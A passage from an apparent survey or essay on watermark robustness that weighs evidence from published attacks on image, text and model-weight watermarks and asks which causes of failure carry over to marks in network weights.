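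Attacks that mostly fail do sometimes get published. *Sandcastles in the Storm* (Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues, 2025) tested the random-walk attack from *Watermarks in the Sand* on marked text and found it much less effective than the theory suggests. The text kept traces of its origin after hundreds of edits, and the programs that judged its quality made many mistakes. The attack removed the mark in 26% of cases, or 10% once human judges had checked the quality. These results don't contradict the theorem, which assumes good judgement and enough steps, but they are a reason not to treat it as a forecast of how well attacks work in practice.

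Studies that retest many schemes suffer less from this bias because they report the marks that survived as well as those that failed. Lukas and colleagues' study and *WARP* are therefore better evidence than an equal number of papers that each break one scheme. They can err in the other direction, though, since a mark may survive a broad test only because nobody has set out to break it. Gesny and Giboulot also point out that researchers have rarely compared modern image marks with classic ones.

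The cases are also less independent than their number suggests. Many trigger-set marks work by training a network to misclassify altered pictures, many weight watermarks descend from the Uchida design, and a large share of the tests used CIFAR-10. If n results have an average correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information about the general rate as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent results. Eleven schemes with a correlation of 0.5 would count as fewer than two independent ones. Nobody has measured the correlation, but it is surely well above zero. The same small group of people also designed, attacked and surveyed marks in both fields, so the agreement between the fields partly reflects shared habits of testing.

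For these reasons, the number of broken image marks is a poor basis for predicting whether marks in weights will fail. It is more informative to ask why each attack worked and whether the same cause applies to weights. StirMark's distortions and the reordering of neurons both defeat detectors that look for the mark at fixed positions, so anyone who understood why StirMark worked could have predicted the neuron attack without knowing how many image marks had failed. Template removal and weight shifting both exploit published knowledge of how the owner reads the mark, and that cause is present wherever designers publish their methods.

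Other causes of image watermark failure apply less well to model weights. Sensitivity attacks fail if the owner keeps the detector private. Regeneration works on pictures because attackers can download an image generator good enough to redraw them. The nearest equivalent for a language model is to train a replacement, which few thieves could afford.
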